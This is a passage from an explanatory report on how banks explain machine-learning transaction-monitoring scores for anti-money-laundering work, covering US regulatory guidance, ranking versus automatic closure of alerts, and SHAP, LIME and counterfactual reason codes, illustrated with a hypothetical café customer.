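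According to Morrison Foerster, none of this creates new expectations for banks, though it suggests what examiners may ask. It also divides what is a single process for the bank. A fixed rule may raise the café's alert, a random forest may score it, and a language model may summarize the file. The rule is probably outside both documents, while the random forest falls under the April guidance and the language model under the November framework. An examiner who wants to know why the bank reported the café has to follow the case through all three systems.

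### What examiners do in practice

Federal examiners had begun asking about AI before the framework existed. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), citing six people familiar with the matter, reported that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks of AI. Those risks go well beyond the models banks use for monitoring, so the reports show more interest in AI at banks but not that examiners now demand reasons for individual scores.

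State examiners may matter as much as federal ones. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many of those banks are well below the federal threshold of $30 billion, so a small bank could get more direction on its AI from a state examiner than from the federal guidance.

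Federal policy for small banks has moved the other way. Since February 2026, the OCC has used shorter anti-money-laundering procedures for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* explains that these procedures let examiners rely more heavily on the bank's own independent testing if it is satisfactory. An examiner who does so may never look at the model, in which case the only outside view of it comes from what the tester chose to check.

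Regulators have also changed what happens after an examiner finds a problem. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that a bank must fix. The OCC said it aimed to concentrate on the most significant risks and violations. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder to issue, because the senator feared the policies would obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI. This worry has some merit for monitoring models. An opaque model can go wrong long before anyone can point to a missed report, so an examiner who may object only to serious, demonstrable harm will often object too late.

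No published enforcement order appears to have been based on a bank's failure to explain its model's output. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 as focused on willful misconduct and repeat offenders. In one case, New York's financial regulator secured $50 million from Swedbank for withholding information about its dealings with the law firm at the center of the Panama Papers, not for its monitoring.

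This absence is weaker evidence than it looks. Examination reports are confidential, so examiners may have objected to unexplained scores many times without the public knowing. And when a bad model leads to missed reports, regulators don't need to argue about explanations, because the missed reports are easier to prove. Still, no public case supports a vendor's claim that banks will face penalties unless they can explain every score.

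### Reasons for closing an alert

For closed alerts, the reasons an examiner might want are mostly a person's rather than the model's. Under the fourth of the October 2025 answers, banks need not document a decision not to file. This applies to individual decisions and does not affect the documents that describe and test the model. A bank could in principle have a thick validation file for its model but no note on why it closed the café's alert.

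FinCEN and the regulators did not discourage such notes. FinCEN had encouraged them in 2006, without requiring them, and the 2025 answer leaves the choice to the bank. The note need not go beyond what the bank's own procedures call for. In most cases a short statement will do, and a complex investigation may deserve more. For the café, this would be enough:

> I closed this alert on May 14. The owner supplied a catering contract and invoices for $131,000. The wires went to the food importer named in the contract. I checked the importer's website and trade registration.

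"Reviewed, not suspicious" is even shorter, but it gives a later reader nothing to check.

The strongest reason to keep such notes is that whether a bank must file a report can depend on whether it knew of a reasonable explanation. If the café later turns out to have laundered money, the bank will want to show which facts it examined and which explanation it accepted. Two years later, the investigator may have left and the owner may have taken down the website. Without the note, the bank would have a record of the 14 cash deposits but no evidence that anyone had considered them.

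Independent testing is another reason to record why an alert was closed. With a note, a tester can judge whether the closure was sound by checking the invoices against the wires, rather than repeating the investigation. The note also helps the next investigator. A café with a regular catering contract will set off the same rule every month, and without the note someone will have to ask the owner for the same invoices again.

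Closed alerts are also used as examples of innocent activity when training the next model. An investigator may have closed one alert because of solid invoices and another because the queue was long and the amounts were small. If the reasons weren't recorded, developers can't identify and remove the doubtful example.

If the bank's own procedures require a note, leaving it out breaches the bank's controls, whatever regulators have said about the law. FinCEN's current filing instructions also still call for records when a bank assesses cash transactions near $10,000. The café's alert began with such transactions, so this bank would be unwise to rely on the October answer alone.

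There are reasonable arguments for writing less. A bank that closes 100,000 alerts a year and spends two minutes on each note uses more than 3,300 staff hours that could go to more important cases. Notes written to satisfy an auditor also tend to become standard phrases. A careless note can hurt the bank, because it proves that someone saw the facts and dismissed them. A sensible compromise would be for investigators to record the deciding fact when they close an alert that looked serious, and to use a code such as "known payroll" for trivial ones.

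Investigators often have to ask the customer for that deciding fact, and some banks have hesitated to ask for fear of revealing a SAR. The regulators addressed this in a joint statement in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may not disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal its existence, but it may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money. An investigator can therefore ask the café's owner for the catering invoices before deciding.

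### The proposed program rules

The rules that do bind banks may also change. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a new program rule, mainly on the theme that supervisors have paid too much attention to paperwork. The preamble quotes the Treasury secretary's complaint about a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic" failures to carry out a properly established program, and they would have to give FinCEN a chance to comment before taking such action. FinCEN also says in its press release that examiners and auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgment for a program the bank has reasonably designed around its risks.

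Under the proposal, using AI could count in a bank's favor. FinCEN's director would weigh several factors before acting against a bank or when reviewing an action proposed by another regulator. One factor, according to the law firm Pillsbury, is whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its program. Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* quotes the wording, which covers "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools". In federated learning, several banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data. The tools must produce "demonstrable outputs" as evidence that the program works.

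A bank could earn this credit with a model that nobody can explain, provided the results are good. That is a defensible policy, since the purpose of monitoring is to catch launderers. But banks rarely learn which reports helped the police, so a bank might offer a high yield as evidence, which shows only that investigators agreed with the model. Reasons for individual alerts would usefully supplement the yield. A bank could show, for instance, that the model found a ring of accounts passing money to one another that none of the bank's rules covered.

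The proposal would also make it harder for an examiner to object to a model only because it is opaque. An examiner who distrusts random forests would be substituting a personal judgment for the bank's. The examiner would have a better argument if nobody at the bank knew which typologies the model covers, because it is hard to call a program reasonably designed around the bank's risks if the bank can't say which risks its main control detects.

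The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the Fed's version would have banks build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and direct resources to higher-risk customers, and would focus supervision on the same significant or systemic failures. The summary contains nothing specific about AI.

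None of these rules was final when Morrison Foerster reviewed them on October 26, 2026. FinCEN proposes that a final rule take effect 12 months after it is issued, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not take effect until December 2027. Until then, examiners must use the existing program rule, which was written before most banks had models to explain.

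## Does it matter whether the model ranks alerts or creates them?

How much explanation a monitoring model needs depends largely on how the bank uses it. The model can rank the alerts that rules have raised, close the least promising ones, or raise alerts itself. The bank uses the café's score for a different decision in each case, so a different person has to account for it.

### Putting alerts in order

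Suppose the rule for cash just under $10,000 has flagged the café, and a model then moves the alert to the top of the queue. The investigator who opens it already has a reason for the alert, because the rule points to the 14 deposits. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Naser Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) calls rules "self-explainable" and notes that auditors often require this.

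The model has affected only how soon someone reads the alert. The manager who runs the queue can justify that order by showing that high-scored alerts led to reports more often in the past. This evidence is about alerts in general, which is enough to justify the order of work. The investigator still decides what happens to the café and explains why.

The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou followed tested this arrangement with a random forest that scored alerts from 1 to 100. The staff who plan the workload handed out the highest-scored alerts first so that reports would go out sooner. When one planner heard that an update might remove the score, they said, "Don't take it away." But a planner also admitted not knowing what a low score meant.

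Staff may read too much into a low score. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, trained six standard models on alerts from 2020 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and tested them on alerts from 2021. Given one alert that the bank had reported and one it had dismissed, the best model would score the reported one higher about three times in four. At that level of accuracy, many reportable alerts end up low in the queue. A working system should do better, because the researchers did not tune the models and gave them only summary figures on each customer's transactions.

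### Closing alerts that nobody reads

The same European bank also let its model close the lowest-scored alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. The bank limited the test to alerts from its simpler scenarios, and a dedicated team checked the closed alerts, but the investigators never saw them.

Here the score determines the alert's disposition, and no investigator can explain it. The rule explains only why the café's alert exists, which is if anything a reason not to close it. According to the Dutch Banking Association, the justification for closing such an alert is that its chance of becoming a SAR is below a set threshold. The managers who chose the threshold and the validators who tested the model can defend that policy, but they may be unable to defend its result for one café. A data scientist at the European bank doubted that anyone could say an alert "closed because of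 this and that."

An American bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, but it can still make automatic closures easier to explain. The Dutch Banking Association suggests giving the model some features that count in a customer's favor, such as a long and stable history. A person could then check the reason for a closure, for example that the café had deposited similar amounts every month for six years.

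From July 2027, EU rules will require meaningful human intervention when software helps decide to refuse a customer or block a payment. The Dutch Banking Association's list of such decisions does not include closing an alert. This is understandable, since customers have no reason to complain about a closed alert, but it leaves the bank's own checks as the main safeguard for the public when software closes alerts.

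### What a filter saves and what it misses

Naser Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Feedzai, tested a filter on real data from a bank. The filter used facts about each customer and the network of accounts around them, and could remove 80% of false alerts while keeping more than 90% of true ones.

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, cite a more cautious filter, a graph model that removed over 33.3% of false alerts and kept 98.8% of true ones. They credit it to Xu, Wang and Tao (2025), in *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering Detection with Self-Attention Graph Neural Networks*, but that paper contains neither figure. Xu and colleagues classified synthetic transactions rather than filtering alerts. In a test on 10,000 transactions, their model caught 13 of 14 laundering transactions but also raised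 554 false alarms. Xu and colleagues also mention work by Jensen and Iosifidis on sorting alerts with deep learning, which fits the description better and may be the real source. Until someone traces the two percentages to a documented test, they can serve as an illustration but not as evidence of what filters achieve.

Suppose a bank's rules raise 10,000 alerts, of which 300 are truly suspicious, meaning that a careful investigator with the full file would escalate them. The table applies both pairs of rates to these alerts, assuming the 80% filter keeps exactly 90% of the truly suspicious ones.

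| | Filter cited by Shahbazi and colleagues | Filter of Naser Eddin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts closed | 3,230 | 7,760 |
| Suspicious alerts closed | 4 | 30 |
| Alerts left for investigators | 6,766 | 2,210 |

The second filter avoids about 4,560 more reviews but misses 26 more suspicious alerts. If a first review takes 20 minutes, the bank would save roughly 58 hours of work for each additional suspicious alert it misses. Managers need to decide whether that is a good trade, given what else staff would do with the time and how serious the missed cases are, and write down why. The Dutch Banking Association also wants banks to state how much missed suspicious activity they accept. It calls a "no SAR left behind" standard unrealistic when a model replaces rules, which is fair because rules and investigators miss cases too.

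### What a random check can show

Banks that close alerts automatically usually have staff check some of them at random. Suppose the bank uses the cautious filter and checks 300 of the 3,234 closed alerts. Each of the four suspicious ones has a 9.3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − 300/3,234)⁴ ≈ 0.68.

The checkers will miss all four suspicious alerts about two times in three. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they would have to read about 1,700 alerts, more than half of those the filter closed, which would eliminate most of the saving.

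A clean sample is still useful evidence against a serious failure. If a faulty update led the filter to close 100 of the 300 suspicious alerts, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include several of them. If the filter had closed 31 or more, there would be a more than 95% chance that the sample contained at least one. Managers who find none can be fairly confident that the filter kept at least about 90% of the suspicious alerts, but they cannot tell 90% from 98.8%, which is the difference between the two filters in the table.

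Repeating the check helps. If the bank closes this many alerts every month and checks 300 of them, it should find four or five suspicious ones in a year, and the chance of finding none falls below 1%. But a year's results describe a single filter only if the model and the customers stay much the same, and launderers have good reason to change their methods.

All these figures assume that checkers recognize every suspicious alert in a sample, but they often review sampled alerts more quickly than others. If a quick review catches only half of the suspicious alerts, the chance of finding nothing in the first sample rises from 68% to 83%.

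A count of missed alerts also doesn't show whether they are connected. The four might be unrelated, or they might be four cafés wiring cash to the same company, in which case the bank has missed a laundering ring. Checkers can look for such patterns by adding samples from particular rule scenarios or from scores just below the threshold. They have to work out for themselves which typology a missed alert belongs to. According to the Dutch Banking Association, an explanation of the score doesn't help with this, because the score was too low to reflect the suspicious behavior.

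Sampling also cannot explain why the bank closed a particular alert. If the police arrest the café's owner and an examiner asks why the bank closed the alert in May, the bank can answer that it checked 300 other alerts and found nothing wrong. That is a reasonable defense of the filter, but it gives no reason for closing the café's alert.

### When a low rank amounts to closure

Ranking seems to avoid these problems. Someone still reads every alert, so a wrong score delays a case by some days but does not lose it. On this view, the bank needs to show that the ranking works on average and can leave individual scores unexplained.

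The argument holds only if staff reach the end of the queue. Suppose the bank can review only 6,766 alerts before the next 10,000 arrive. If it always starts with the highest scores, nobody reads the bottom 3,234, which are the same alerts that the cautious filter would have closed. The bank misses the same four cases. It also has no approved threshold and no team checking the unread alerts, because officially they are still open. Closing the alerts automatically is more honest, because someone has to decide to do it.

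Such backlogs could well become more common. Raymond Chan of the HKMA, Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes fixed rules as "under growing strain" in the foreword to its *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). Transactions on Hong Kong's instant payment system more than tripled in four years, and a rule with a fixed threshold tends to raise more alerts as payments increase.

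A low rank can also affect how investigators treat the alerts they do read. At the European bank, investigators saw each alert marked as high, medium or low risk. One thought a low mark might suggest that the alert would probably be closed anyway. Gerlings and Constantiou warn that investigators will put less effort into low-scored alerts, although they base this on interviews and did not measure it. They propose either removing the score from investigators' screens or adding an explanation. Removing the score takes less work and lets planners go on using it, though investigators who know the queue is sorted can still guess the score.

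A model that only ranks alerts needs little explanation if the bank reviews them all, but much more if it doesn't. Managers can check the bank's records to see how many of the lowest-scored tenth of alerts staff opened within a month, how long those reviews took and how many led to a case. If staff regularly stop at some point in the queue, the bank should treat that point as a threshold for closing alerts, with the same approval and random checks as any other such threshold.

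### Models that raise alerts themselves

In the third position, the model scores every customer in its scope, and the bank opens an alert on anyone above the threshold, without a rule raising an alert first. HSBC developed a system of this kind with Google and piloted it in 2021. According to HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the system finds two to four times more financial crime than the bank found before, with 60% fewer false positives.

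Google Cloud also reports a 60% fall for the system, but in all alerts rather than just false ones. If 4% of the old alerts were justified, 60% fewer alerts would mean that 20% to 40% of the new ones were justified, while 60% fewer false alerts would mean 17% to 29%. Either would be a large improvement, but HSBC and Google both have an interest in the system's reputation.

The comparison with the past is also imperfect, because part of the increase may be cases that HSBC would have caught anyway. Regulation Asia's *Shedding light on HSBC's use of machine learning for transaction monitoring* quotes the bank as saying that staff may previously have found some of this activity by hand or through less formal controls. O'Donogue's *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* reports a more modest figure given in 2025 by Nish Ranatunga, who heads the bank's work on financial crime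 models. He said the bank had more than twice as many SARs as under the old rules, and he did not credit machine learning alone.

DNB, Norway's largest bank, has given researchers data instead of publishing headline results. Jullum et al. (2020) found that their model outperformed the bank's existing approach. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used DNB transactions from 2014 to 2016. It counted transactions as suspicious if compliance staff had investigated them thoroughly, and the bank had reported most of these. Outsiders can examine the methods in such studies, but tests on past data do not show how many live alerts investigators would confirm.

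When a model creates alerts, the decision to investigate a customer at all needs a reason. The Google Cloud account describes HSBC's model as recognizing suspicious activity "without us telling it what to look for." This is the model's appeal, but it also means that nobody can tell from its design why it raised an alert, so someone has to work out the reason afterwards.

An investigator may not find the reason for an alert by looking at the account. To detect money mules, HSBC's system examines a customer's counterparties and their counterparties in turn. The café might get a high score because Oakline Trading, which received its wires, had passed money to an account that the bank already suspected. An investigator who read only the café's own transactions would see the cash and the wires but miss the link behind the alert, and might accept the catering invoices too easily.

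The investigator must still reach an independent conclusion, using the model's reason only as a lead. *DELATOR* (2022), which describes a model for finding suspicious clients at Brazil's Inter Bank, notes that Brazil requires a specialist to analyze the client manually before the authorities act.

The bank may also have to explain why there was no alert. Under a rule, it can point out that the café's deposits stayed below the limit. Any bank that scores its customers with a model will leave most of them without an alert, and HSBC has 39 million customers, according to Celent's *HSBC*, a case study of the system. If a customer without an alert turns out to be a launderer, only an analysis of the model can show whether the model lacked the relevant feature or gave it too little weight.

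Banks can reduce the problem by keeping their existing alerts. At one Hong Kong bank described by Fintech News Hong Kong, a first model ranks the alerts from existing systems and a second then weighs the customer's activity as a whole, so investigators can still begin with the original alert. Another option, described by the Dutch Banking Association, is to train a separate small model for each typology. The café's alert would then arrive labeled as suspected structuring. But models trained separately are poor at spotting the combinations of features that make machine learning useful. A bank that uses a single general model to catch them has to work out from the score itself which facts about the café produced it.

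## How are the reasons for a score computed?

The bank computes the reasons for the café's score of 0.85 in a separate calculation after the model has finished. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which divides the score into credits, one for each of the model's inputs. Investigators are usually shown the largest credits next to the score as reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "rapid movement of funds".

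The bank first chooses a group of customers to compare the café with. It then computes the credits, merges inputs that describe the same behavior, keeps the few with the largest credits, and describes them in phrases that include the café's figures. Each step involves a choice, and different choices can give the investigator different reasons for the same score.

### Dividing a score between two inputs

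Suppose the model has only two inputs. S records whether an account takes in cash deposits just under $10,000, and P records whether money leaves it quickly. Both are true of the café. The café's score is 0.85 and the average in the comparison group is 0.05, so the attribution divides the difference of 0.80 between S and P.

The method fixes one input at the café's value, lets the other vary as it does in the comparison group, and averages the resulting scores. The average is 0.15 with S fixed and 0.25 with P fixed. With both fixed, the score is the café's own, 0.85. The amount each input adds depends on which is fixed first, so the method calculates that amount for both orders and takes the average.

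| Order | Added by S | Added by P |
|---|---|---|
| S first, then P | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 |
| P first, then S | 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The credits are 0.35 for S and 0.45 for P, which add up to 0.80. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues derived the same calculation at Wells Fargo to explain declined loans, using a single approved applicant as the comparison.

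The economist Lloyd Shapley published the general rule in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out i. |T| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(T) is the average score with those inputs fixed to the café's values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half, as in the table. The second bracket is how much the average score changes when input i is also fixed to the café's value.

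Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They showed that no other way of dividing a score into one credit per input has all of these properties:

- The credits and the average score add up to the customer's score.
- An input that is missing from the customer's record gets no credit.
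- If developers change the model so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall.

This proof is the main reason SHAP became the standard method. But it takes the averages v(T) as given, and banks can compute them in several ways.

### The combination behind the two credits

S alone raises the average score by 0.10 and P alone raises it by 0.20. The other 0.50 appears only when both are present:

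0.85 − 0.15 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.50

The Shapley rule splits this joint effect equally between the two inputs, so S gets 0.10 + 0.25 and P gets 0.20 + 0.25. But the true reason for the café's high score is the combination of cash deposits just under $10,000 with the money quickly leaving the account. An investigator who sees one code for the deposits and another for the speed will probably take them for two separate problems.

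A different model could produce the same codes. Suppose its score rose by 0.35 for the deposits and by 0.45 for the speed, whatever else was true of the account. The credits would be identical, but with only S fixed, the average score would be 0.40 instead of 0.15. The investigator couldn't tell from the codes which model the bank was using.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that when each input gets a single credit, that number combines the input's own effect and its joint effects with other inputs. They propose SHAP interaction values, which report the joint effect of each pair of inputs separately. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to combinations of three or more inputs.

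Banks can thus compute joint effects, but deciding which ones to show is harder, because a model with 280 inputs has 39,060 pairs and about 3.6 million triples. A practical compromise would be to check a short list of pairs that match known typologies, and to print one combined code whenever a pair's joint effect is larger than either separate effect. The café would then get a single code for cash just under $10,000 followed by quick wires.

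### How TreeSHAP gets the averages

The Shapley formula needs an average score for every possible set of inputs. That means four averages for two inputs, about a million for 20, and an 85-digit number for 280. TreeSHAP, a method developed by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids calculating them all for models made of decision trees, such as the random forests that several banks use. It uses the structure of the trees to get exact results.

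A decision tree is a series of questions about a customer that ends in a score. When TreeSHAP reaches a question about a fixed input, it follows the café's answer. When the input isn't fixed, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training customers who went that way. In the invented tree below, the first question is whether money leaves quickly, and the next is about the deposits. Its training data covers 1,680 customers.

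| | Cash deposits just under $10,000 | No such deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Money leaves quickly | 0.85 (30 customers) | 0.15 (180 customers) |
| Money stays longer | 0.05 (70 customers) | 0.02 (1,400 customers) |

With S fixed, TreeSHAP follows both answers to the first question. One customer in eight moves money quickly, so it weights 0.85 by 1/8 and 0.05 by 7/8, which gives 0.15. With P fixed, it stays in the top row and averages 30 customers at 0.85 with 180 at 0.15, which gives 0.25. These are the same averages as in the two-input calculation.

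For a forest, the method does this for every tree and combines the credits. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which describes a newer and faster algorithm, explains that only the inputs on the path to an end point matter at that end point. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes the money-mule system of the Singapore bank OCBC, which limits its trees to eight questions in a row. Each path therefore involves at most eight of the model's 280 inputs.

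When TreeSHAP fixes S, it makes the questionable assumption that one customer in eight moves money quickly, although 30 of the 100 customers with deposits like the café's do. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this approximation imperfect and contrasts it with interventional TreeSHAP, which fills in unfixed inputs with values from a chosen set of background customers, regardless of the café's other inputs. The three approaches give different credits for the same tree and café.

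| How the method fills in an unfixed input | S | P |
|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP, with the tree's own branch weights | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP, with values from all 1,680 customers | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Exact averages among customers who share the café's fixed value | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The leading reason is P in the first two rows and S in the third. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Interventional and exact averages match only if the inputs are independent, which is rare in banking, where most inputs describe the same few accounts. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the choices behind their attributions. Banks should do the same in their model documents, because a validator who doesn't know which version the bank used can't reproduce its reasons.

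OCBC's credits are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a customer is a mule and the chance that the customer is not. In one of its examples, recent incoming payments get a credit of +0.34, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. That would raise a probability of 50% to 58%, but one of 5% only to 7%. If a bank prints raw credits next to a score between 0 and 1, investigators may misread +0.34 as 34 percentage points.

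### Whom to compare the café with

Software that explains tree models often uses the average customer as the default baseline. Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* describes the baseline for a random forest as the model's expected output over its training data. The average customer may be someone with a salary and a mortgage, so any café looks unusual by comparison because of its cash.

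Comparing the café with a narrower group of customers can completely change the reasons given for its score. In the invented tree, 70 customers make deposits like the café's but keep the money longer, and they score 0.05. The café differs from them only in speed, so P gets the whole difference of 0.80 and S gets nothing. If the café is instead compared with the 180 customers who move money quickly but make no such deposits, S gets the whole difference of 0.70.

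*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows the same effect in simulated credit records. One declined applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The leading reason for the decline was the missed payments when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. With the same model, it changed to credit use when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar payment histories.

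American credit rules offer some help in choosing a comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official interpretations of Regulation B, which governs the reasons lenders give for refusing credit, mention comparing an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. The April 2026 guidance on models has no equivalent for monitoring. For an investigator, other cafés would usually be the most useful group, since FinCEN's guide says a SAR should explain how the activity differs from that of similar customers. For a validator who wants to know why the café crossed the alert threshold, accounts just below the threshold may be a better choice.

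### Merging inputs and keeping the largest

Real models have many inputs that measure the same behavior. OCBC computes its features over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so a burst of outgoing payments may show up in a dozen inputs, each with a small share of the credit for the score. If the bank listed the inputs separately, those describing one behavior could fill the list of reasons, or the behavior could be left out because no single input got much credit.

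Google's monitoring product groups its features into families. In an example from Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs*, a customer gets 0.8 for unusually rapid movement of funds, 0.4 for card spending and −0.2 for outgoing wires. According to Munoz and Minnis, in *How Machine Learning can help fight money laundering*, Capital One instead starts with several hundred features and, before training, uses a statistical test to remove those that mask others.

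Adding up the credits of related inputs can give a different result from treating them as one input from the start. Suppose the café's model has a 7-day and a 30-day version of P, and either one is enough for it to treat the account as fast-moving. The Shapley rule now gives S 0.43 and each version of P 0.18. Together the two versions get 0.37, less than the 0.45 P received as a single input, and S becomes the leading reason. A bank that wants credits for behaviors should group related inputs before running the calculation.

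The bank then decides how many reasons to show. OCBC keeps the ten largest credits. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes sending investigators the top three, but the proposal was tested only on synthetic data. American law generally limits a lender's notice about a credit score to four key factors, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them, according to West Virginia Banker (2011). Monitoring has no such limit. A short list is easier to read but may account for little of the score. Across 400 customers at OCBC, the 15 most influential inputs received only about 46% of all credit, counting positive and negative credits alike.

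### Factors that lower the score

Some inputs make an account look less suspicious. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering*, a paper from SAS, which sells monitoring software, gives an example much like the café. The model's estimate starts at an average of 37% and rises to 84%, mainly because of the number of transactions, their amounts and the fact that they are below $10,000. The customer is a cash-intensive business, which lowers the estimate.

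A bank that shows only positive credits would leave out factors that lowered the score, although one of these could be the start of an innocent explanation. OCBC shows the ten largest credits, positive or negative, and marks the direction of each, so a strong mitigating factor is included.

Google's advice on negative credits is harder to defend. A negative credit means that, by the model's measure, this customer's wires were less typical of suspicious accounts than the comparison group's, but they may still be illegitimate. In Google's example, the outgoing wires lowered the score, and Google concludes that it is "unlikely that this needs inspection." The main reason for that customer's score is rapid movement of funds, and those funds may have left by wire. An investigator who skipped the café's wires because of a negative credit would miss the name Oakline Trading.

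### Writing the reason code

Input names such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", which OCBC uses, are too cryptic to show investigators. Someone at the bank has to write a phrase for every input or family of inputs, and often separate phrases for high and low values. At OCBC, having either very few or very many open accounts raises the score, so a fixed phrase such as "high number of accounts" would be false for a customer with only one.

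The phrase is much more useful with the customer's figures in it. For the café, the codes might read:

| Credit | Reason code |
|---|---|
| P: +0.45 | Money leaves quickly: $126,000 wired out within 48 hours of deposit, 96% of the cash received |
| S: +0.35 | Cash deposits just under $10,000: 14 in 30 days, of $8,900 to $9,800 each |

The figures come from the café's account, and the investigator can check them in a minute. The Rwandan proposal also includes a measure of how far an account departs from its own behavior over the past 30 days. That would help with an established customer, but the café has been open for only 70 days, so there is little history to compare with.

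Some researchers want to put the codes directly into the report to the authorities. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, proposes a standard format that links SHAP results to the categories of suspicious activity on the SAR form. This could save work, but it would be risky for the café. A high credit for S would presumably lead to the box for structuring. Structuring depends on the customer's purpose, but S measures only the size of the deposits. The explanations in the Rwandan proposal are also meant for direct use in reports, yet the hour and the day of the week are among its model's most influential inputs. A police officer would learn little from reading that a payment arrived at an hour the model scored as unusual.

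Other inputs are hard to check. OCBC counts how many of a customer's contacts have appeared in earlier suspicious transaction reports. If a code gives only the number, the investigator has to find out who those contacts are, so the bank should attach their names.

A bank may also not want to use some inputs as reasons at all. The most influential input at OCBC is the customer's age. Older customers tend to score higher, perhaps because criminals find them easier to recruit. The bank excludes gender and ethnicity from the model. *Explainable deep learning model for predicting money laundering transactions* (Kute, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), which tested SHAP on synthetic data, lists gender, marital status, country of birth and nationality among the data's attributes.

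An investigator can easily confirm that a customer is 71, but age is no reason to suspect anyone. If the bank keeps age in the model but removes it from the list of reasons, the list misleads the investigator about how the score was computed. The bank should either show age in the list or take it out of the model and accept some loss of accuracy. Even if age is removed from the model, other inputs, such as how long the customer has held an account, may partly stand in for it.

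### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is an older alternative to SHAP that works with any kind of model. It creates many altered copies of a case, has the model score them, and fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to those scores (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the sum may use only a limited number of inputs.

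With two inputs, the café has just three altered copies. The model scores them at 0.05 without the quick outflow, 0.15 without the deposits just under $10,000, and 0.02 without either. If the café itself has a weight of 1, a copy with one change ½ and a copy with both changes ¼, the best fit is

score ≈ −0.28 + 0.48 S + 0.58 P

LIME would therefore also rank speed as the main reason and the deposits second. But its formula gives the café 0.78 instead of 0.85, and would give an account with neither feature an impossible score of −0.28. These numbers depend on the weights used in the fit, and Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make this kind of fit reproduce the Shapley credits. SAS considers LIME generally unsuitable for compliance, partly because it is hard to define how close a copy must be to count as local.

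### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result. With an alert threshold of 0.70, the explanation for the café's alert could read: "There would have been no alert if the money had stayed in the account longer, or if the cash deposits had not been just under $10,000." Either change would bring the score below the threshold, to 0.05 or 0.15. Unlike the two separate codes, this sentence shows that the alert depended on the two patterns together.

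Nair and colleagues describe the same idea for loans, where the nearest point on the approved side shows applicants the smallest improvement they need. Finding the nearest point requires a common scale, and there is no obvious way to decide whether making three fewer deposits is a smaller change than keeping the money two days longer. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) starts by using the Shapley credits to find which factors work for or against a result.

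Counterfactuals can help a loan applicant get approved, but they would also help a launderer avoid an alert, so a bank has to keep them internal. Investigators can still use them to decide what to check first, but they are not proof, because the café's money could have stayed in the account for a month and still have come from crime.

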